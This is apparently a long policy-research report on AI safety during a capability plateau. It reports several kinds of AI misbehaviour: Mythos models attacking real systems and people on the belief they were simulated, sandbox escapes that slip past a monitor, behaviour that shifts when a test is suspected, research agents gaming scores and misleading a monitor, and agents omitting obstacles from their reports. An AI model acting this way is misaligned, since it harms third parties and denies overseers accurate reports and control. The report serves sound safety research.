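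*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. An agent with internet access that pursues its task too hard and finds arguments for ignoring its limits can do real harm without a plan to take over or more than human ability.

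These incidents do not show how often such behaviour occurs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found four in which Claude models broke into real systems. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because few of those transcripts gave the model a chance to break into a real system. All four cases came from exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

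Controlled tests give better estimates of how often models misbehave. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This drop supports the view that developers can reduce misbehaviour once they know about it. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

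AISI tested whether models could escape from a sandbox when researchers told them to try. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off the monitor 45% of the time, 凤凰网 reports. Earlier models did so less than 15% of the time. Counting the refusals, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor, which had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

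Anthropic's test measures how often a model breaks out of its sandbox unprompted, and AISI's measures how well it can break out. Training can apparently make unprompted escapes much less frequent even as models get better at escaping. After a plateau, models would not get much better at escaping, but they would keep their existing ability, so safety would still depend on training and secure sandboxes.

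### When the model suspects a test

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real use. Testers would then measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

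The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not whether it acted differently as a result. To check for that, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings review audit transcripts, and an AI judge scored how strongly signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) interprets the results as showing that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

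Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning shows it suspected a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is much weaker evidence of alignment.

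Models can already recognise tests, so they would continue to do so during a plateau. Testers would have years to make tests more like real work, but developers might train new versions of the models on published descriptions of old tests.

### AI researchers whose ability stays fixed

AI can also do alignment research, and a plateau would give people much longer to use it for that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the best route to aligning superintelligence is to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, then use it to help with the rest. He says this could fail if there is too little time, money or computing power, if there are too few examples of good alignment research to learn from, or if people put too little effort into adapting AI to the job. In a fast takeoff, time could run out before AI had done enough of this research. A plateau would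 remove that problem and give people years to work on the others, though it might also begin before AI reached the level of top experts.

With ten years of access to the same kind of AI researcher, people could learn how far to trust it by having it repeat old experiments, recording which of its conclusions held up, and finding out which mistakes it tends to make. It could also run slow experiments, such as studies of failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, but the extra time would not improve its judgment.

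Today's AI is already useful for alignment problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. Each test used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

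Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores about 24%, compared with 35% under an ordinary average, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

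The leading methods improved results on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding computing power for training, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

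A separate experiment used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covers only these failures, so the similar scores do not mean that the two versions are equally well aligned overall.

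Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

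AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even 60% could be close to guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

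The task is hard even for human researchers. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only an estimated 53% of the time, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping the clearest cases. Part of the problem, then, is that experts have not settled what good safety research looks like. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models have a similar weakness in AI research more broadly. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. The models chose similar topics but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers thought their ideas less likely to succeed.

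If AI stopped improving now, alignment teams would have cheap, fast help with any failure they could measure, but people would still have to choose the problems and build the measurements. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn against handing over too much, because even an AI that is not trying to sabotage its research may make systematic errors on hard-to-check questions that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next, more capable system was safe. During a plateau there would be no such system, and mistaken methods would be applied to models whose behaviour people could keep observing. Some errors would show up in use, though rare failures could stay hidden for years.

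### Research that stays useful

Honest reporting becomes more important as people check less of the work themselves. In two of OpenAI's tests, its new GPT-6.2 models were less likely than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce these omissions. Researchers don't need superhuman ability to measure this kind of honesty well, because they can create the obstacle themselves, for example by removing a file, and see whether the agent reports it.

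Tests also need to stay informative when the model recognises them. Testers can give a model the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and measure how much its behaviour changes. If it barely changes, the other test results would be more believable, provided the model doesn't also suspect that the version without clues is a test. Real incidents are a good source of realistic tests. OpenAI based a test for *GPT-6 Astra* on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

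Monitoring needs research even if models stop improving, because several properties it relies on have already weakened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they expected. One is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning will miss whatever the model does not need to write. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, so long and complicated schemes remain easier to catch.

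A plateau in ability would not automatically stop this decline. Developers could still train models to write less to save money, which would leave monitors with less evidence. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against its monitor could also teach the model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. Research on making models cheaper without making them harder to monitor would therefore be especially valuable in a plateau.

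Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could reveal what a model does not write down. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged it too immature to detect models that only appear aligned. Anthropic now uses it to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, but an AI judge still has to interpret those signs. A plateau would let researchers study the same family of models for years, instead of starting again with each new generation. They could test their tools on models in which they had planted a hidden aim, and these models could be as capable as the ones in everyday use.

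## Making systems of fixed ability reliable

A system's ability is what it can achieve at its best, for instance on at least one of several tries. Its reliability is how consistently it does what it is able to do. While models improve quickly, a user who needs more reliability can often wait for the next model, but during a plateau somebody has to engineer that reliability into existing systems.

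### The parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is getting the same result when the system repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is keeping up performance when a user rewords the request, a tool fails or a database returns its columns in a different order.
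- Predictability is how well the system's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is a limit on how much damage a failure does.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and score it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes score 1, and four score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

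Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Discrimination helps with this because it means the model has higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

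The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. The agents coped well with injected tool failures, yet many still had trouble when instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only in customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, but the results suggest that reliability does not simply follow from ability.

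### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

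An agent can also become more reliable by fixing its mistakes. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's task lengths. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and doubling the length squares the chance of success. If T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability q is T × ln(q)/ln(0.5). By this formula, a system that succeeds half the time on 8-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, 99% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes and 99.9%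 of the time on tasks of about 42 seconds.

Each extra nine of reliability thus divides the task length by ten. When Ord wrote, task lengths were doubling every seven months, so new models would make up a factor of ten in about two years, or about one year at the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. In a plateau, new models would not make up the difference.

Newer analysis does not support a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, sets how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. A value of 1 gives Ord's model, and a lower value means the failure rate falls over the course of the task. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If k is 0.6, the system with a 50% length of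 8 hours has an 80% length of about 73 minutes and a 99% length of about 25 seconds.

Nobody knows the 99% length with any precision. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that METR's gives a 99% length 20 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% length accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

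*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that these curves can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. If some tasks are hard for an agent and others easy, but its failure rate stays constant during each task, its successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy kind. The combined curve will then look as if the failure rate fell during each task.

Zhao also tested whether the same steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. A small open-weight model worked through 100 chains of arithmetic, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. In both models, the biggest cause of the drop appeared to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Success rates per step measured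 on short tasks can therefore be higher than those on long ones.

When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value for step 24, the error rate fell back to about that of a short task. This was one artificial kind of task, but splitting long jobs at points where someone can verify the intermediate result is an easy way to get more out of a model that isn't improving.

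Greater consistency helps only on tasks that a system can already complete some of the time. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding every time on the mixed tasks would have raised its overall success rate from about half to two-thirds. The tasks it always failed required more ability, better tools or help from a person.

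### How reliable current systems are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used those answers to calculate its chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%.

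If each answer were independently right 97% of the time, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because wrong answers cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

These scores do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong. Without tools, individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores on a single try.

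Users can make a model somewhat more consistent by letting it reason for longer. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure rose from 63% at low effort to 81% at high effort. The gain was 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on visual ones, and visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning would still be an option if capability plateaued, but it requires more computing power and would do little for a system that has to read images.

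Scores also improved quickly between models, from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2. Rabanser and colleagues found much slower improvement, partly because they tried to separate reliability from accuracy, whereas this measure rises whenever a model answers more questions correctly. They also tested older models.

Models also often guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with the factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon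 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% will give about 24 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% will give fewer than two. All four are leading models, so such a large difference probably depends more on how developers train them than on how capable they are.

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example of what long engineering on one task can achieve. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures for more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, the taxis had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo puts the differences at 841 and 55 crashes. This implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58, so the figure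 for serious crashes depends on very few events even after 270 million miles.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, which did not solve the problem. These failures would have been very hard to predict from Waymo's crash statistics, because construction closures are rare and an earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers only on surface streets.

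Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make its past driving record a weaker guide to how its cars drive now. An AI agent's past record would be a weaker guide in the same way if its developer kept changing its tools and instructions during a plateau, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

### Methods and how they fail

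Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always obeys a written rule. Nobody can write down everything that counts as good behaviour for a general-purpose model, so the method is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. For example, a payment system can reject any refund larger than the original charge, and engineers can prove that no sequence of requests gets past that check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the customer service tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Verification gives a guarantee that testing cannot, and AI's skill at writing proofs should reduce the work it takes. But if the rule is incomplete, customers can still lose money even when every proof is correct, for instance because the agent refunds the correct amount to the wrong person.

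Developers can also train models to abstain when unsure. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis instead subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9, so developers could set c much higher for a hospital than for a trivia app.

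This only works if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful, and models have hardly improved at that on open-ended tasks. Confident mistakes are the clearest sign that abstention is failing. In Humanity's First Exam, an AI judge found some expression of doubt in 39% of the failed answers it read from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. A model can also abstain so often that people stop using it, so developers should track how often it declines questions it could have answered correctly.

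Redundancy means having several checkers look at the same work. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. But if 5% of errors get past every checker of the same kind, adding more of them will never bring the share of missed errors below 5%. Models from different companies share blind spots. In one family of four variants from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though the models rarely failed on the other three.

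Running one model three times and taking the majority answer helps only if the model is right more than half the time. If the runs err independently, this raises a 90% success rate to 97% but lowers a 40% success rate to 35%. A software test, a database lookup or a person is likely to add more than another language model, which may share the first model's blind spots. A company can test whether its checks are independent by planting known errors and counting how many get past all the checkers. If two checkers each miss 10% of the errors, and much more than 1% get past both, they share blind spots.

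In a staged deployment, an agent starts with a small number of tasks that are easy to undo and takes on more as its record grows. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into real use. A pilot of 3,000 tasks without a severe failure shows, with about 95% confidence, that the severe failure rate is below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 severe failures in the next million tasks. Pilots are good at catching common failures, but guarding against rare ones requires limits on what the agent can do. A burst of new kinds of incidents after an expansion suggests that the earlier stages did not resemble the new one. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and had to suspend them twice in 2026.

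Incident reporting helps with failures too rare for any one user to recognise as a pattern. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in a million tasks, a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a year will probably never see it, but a shared database might collect dozens of cases. Near misses are worth reporting too, since the freeway incidents that worried California had hurt nobody. In February, Bengio and colleagues noted that most AI risk management was still voluntary. A company that reports its own failures can look worse than a competitor that doesn't. A drop in reports could mean fewer failures or less reporting, so somebody has to audit a sample of the underlying records. Reporting has most clearly failed when the same incident happens again after a supposed fix.

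Human review is the most familiar safeguard and probably the easiest to lose without noticing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but may be unacceptable on its own. As the agent improves, reviewers find fewer errors and have less reason to look carefully. If the agent makes an error in 1% of cases, reviewers who catch 90% of errors let through one per 1,000 cases. If boredom and time pressure mean they catch only 20%, they let through eight per 1,000, although every case is still recorded as approved by a person.

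Employers can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Approval rates close to 100% and shrinking review times are also warning signs. Reviewers will probably stay more alert if they see only the cases that are irreversible or expensive, or that the agent is unsure about. Researchers can study, without stronger AI, how many cases a person can review in a day before attention slips, and which explanations from an agent help reviewers rather than just reassure them.

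### What companies would pay for anyway

Customers want reliable AI, so companies have good reason to improve it without outside funding. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. They also think the gains in calibration and safety suggest deliberate effort by developers. Companies also advertise their progress, as OpenAI did when it included a hallucination rate in its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

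However, the advertised numbers are hard to rely on. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Buyers can't easily check such a figure, and a company gains little by paying for a test that makes its competitors easier to compare. The market is therefore likely to underfund independent measurement.

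Companies can also have too little financial reason to prevent rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent causes $50 million of damage once in every 10 million tasks, an average of $5 per task. If the company's contracts and insurance limit its losses to $1 million, its own share is 10 cents per task, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. It may not know the failure exists, because the agent would usually complete 100,000 tasks without causing it.

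The gap is widest when the victim is not a customer. The Australians whose health insurance portal an OpenAI agent breached had not chosen to use that agent. Waymo, by contrast, has strong reasons to protect pedestrians who aren't its customers, because it owns its cars, US regulators require it to report crashes, and California can take away its permits. Harm from most AI agents is much harder to trace to the company responsible, so research on recording and tracing what agents do would also make companies more willing to pay for prevention.

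### Whether reliability research could end the plateau

Some reliability research would make AI more capable. In Ord's constant-rate model, if a system that completes 8-hour tasks half the time had its failure rate cut tenfold, it would complete 80-hour tasks half the time. The plateau would then be over, if capability is measured by the length of task a system completes half the time. Agents that needed less supervision could also run more AI experiments, which might help someone find a new method that ends a technical plateau.

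More consistent agents would still have the same weak judgment about which research is worth doing, so they could speed up the search only to a limited extent. But the risk is real, even from work that seems purely protective. If an agent succeeds on half its tries and can tell which ones succeeded, it can try four times and have a 94% chance of at least one success. People need agents to get better at telling their successes from their failures in order to know when to trust them, but that improvement would also make the agents more capable.

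Limits on an agent's payments and permissions, incident databases, audits and better human review carry much less of this risk, because they reduce the damage from failures without helping the agent finish longer tasks. Companies are also more likely to underfund these measures. They will probably pay for longer and more consistent agent runs, because customers notice those improvements, so public and charitable money would do more good if it went to limiting severe failures and protecting third parties.

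## Limiting misuse when capabilities stop rising but keep spreading

Cheap, reliable AI is useful to criminals as well as legitimate users. During a plateau, the worst thing an AI system could help someone do would stay roughly the same, but more and more people could get that help.

The company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious use, close accounts and choose who can use the model. In early September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These safeguards protect the public only while nobody can get the same ability elsewhere. Once an open-weight model catches up, people can run it on their own hardware. The Arms Control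 Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can then detect misuse or enforce guardrails.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, and if the price of computing power stayed the same, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $4.6 million three years later.

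The estimate comes from the equation C = k log F + b. C is a model's capability on a scale that combines 38 benchmarks, F is the computing power used to train it, k is how much capability rises with extra computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They then measured how fast b rose among leading models. The three families gave very different values of k, so the yearly fall in cost could be anywhere from zero to fiftyfold. After three years, the $1 billion run could cost anywhere from $8,000 to $1 billion.

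*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a slower estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power required halved every 8.4 months. Cheaper hardware comes on top of better algorithms. Using the earlier figure that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the possibilities look like this:

| What makes the $1 billion run cheaper | Yearly fall | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 5 years |
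| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware only | 1.5-fold | $296 million | $132 million |
| Better algorithms, slower estimate | 2.7-fold | $51 million | $7 million |
| Better algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $4.6 million | $129,000 |
| Ho and colleagues plus cheaper hardware | 9-fold | $1.4 million | $17,000 |

The five-year figures in the last two rows extend the trend much further than the evidence justifies. None of the figures includes staff, data or failed experiments.

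If somebody releases a suitable model, attackers pay only to run it, and that is getting cheaper too. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test falls 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Unadjusted prices for a fixed capability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

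Whether costs would keep falling during a plateau depends on what caused it. In the equation, better algorithms make existing abilities cheaper, but they also improve the best models. A shortage of money alone would therefore slow progress without stopping it, so a true plateau would need another cause.

If capabilities plateaued because researchers had run out of ideas for better algorithms, b would stop rising and training would get cheaper only as hardware did. Developers who were behind could still catch up by adopting methods that others already used. If the largest runs had stopped improving capabilities, perhaps for lack of data, better algorithms might still help smaller models approach the same limit, and costs could keep falling fast. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, but had too little data to test this. If the plateau came from an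 agreed ceiling, costs could fall at full speed unless the agreement also restricted research on algorithms.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in the best models and when it spreads to everyone. During that time, people can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at whichever models are currently best from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The best models need enormous computing clusters, which governments can track, but a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, needs less computing power every year. Something that required a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple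 of years later.

Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the release of open-weight equivalents, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts sooner. She doubts that either would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

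A plateau would remove much of that difficulty. Suppose an ability reaches open-weight models after one year, and hospitals need five years to replace the equipment it threatens. The hospitals are exposed for four years, but in a plateau the exposure ends once they have replaced the equipment. If AI keeps improving, attackers in the fifth year have abilities that first appeared in the fourth, and the new equipment may already be inadequate.

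The threat would still change somewhat during a plateau. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking, and lower prices let attackers try more often. Defenders would also lose their current advantage of being able to use the newest models against attackers who mostly have older ones. Late in a plateau both sides would have equally capable AI, so defenders would have to rely on other advantages, such as access to their own source code and the authority to change it.

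Some defences would be slow to put in place however long the plateau lasted. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a water utility may run control equipment that nobody has updated for decades. Vaccines need clinical trials and factories. These long projects most need to start at the beginning of a buffer.

### Resilience or restricted access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against relying on restricted access in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on context the model doesn't have. Someone preparing a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email, and a marketing department might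 ask for the same things. Training a model to refuse such requests either blocks legitimate work or fails to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and tighten the rules as costs fell. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a defence that relies on a single chokepoint fails all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

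The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who, by Kapoor and Narayanan's account, thinks AI justifies extraordinary government powers because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. This objection would weaken somewhat in a plateau, since new models would bring fewer surprises, though people might still discover unknown abilities in old ones. Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can. A plateau below that level would settle the point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, at least for a while, but would leave the question of misuse open, because an attacker needs only one dangerous ability.

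A more serious problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's position is that resilience requires many institutions to work together. They concede that the US government is bad at this and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. If nobody builds the defences, a few months' delay may be the only protection. Most of their precedents are also harms from which society recovered. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people then improved browsers, operating systems and how they distributed fixes. If the attack were a pandemic, society might suffer much worse harm before it could learn from a first mistake.

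In practice, the two sides' positions overlap. Toner favours short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already described adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI's abilities. A plateau gives a reason to do both, relying on restrictions first and defences later. Restrictions work best at the start, when few organisations have the ability, and weaken every year, whereas defences take years to build and then last. Restrictions should probably also last longer for biology than for most software, because the damage is harder to undo.

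### Cybersecurity

Software security has the best precedent for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding vulnerabilities for years on a scale no person could match, and that anyone could download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. But schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still lack the staff to defend themselves, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put them at real risk.

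Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed a letter in August calling for quick use of a "defenders' window". The signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more fundamental problem. While testing its unreleased models, each company had found flaws in some of the cryptography on which the internet relies. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing them requires changing algorithms rather than correcting code. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which were designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government,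 restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

Three days earlier, eight technology companies had backed the government's call for a faster switch to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

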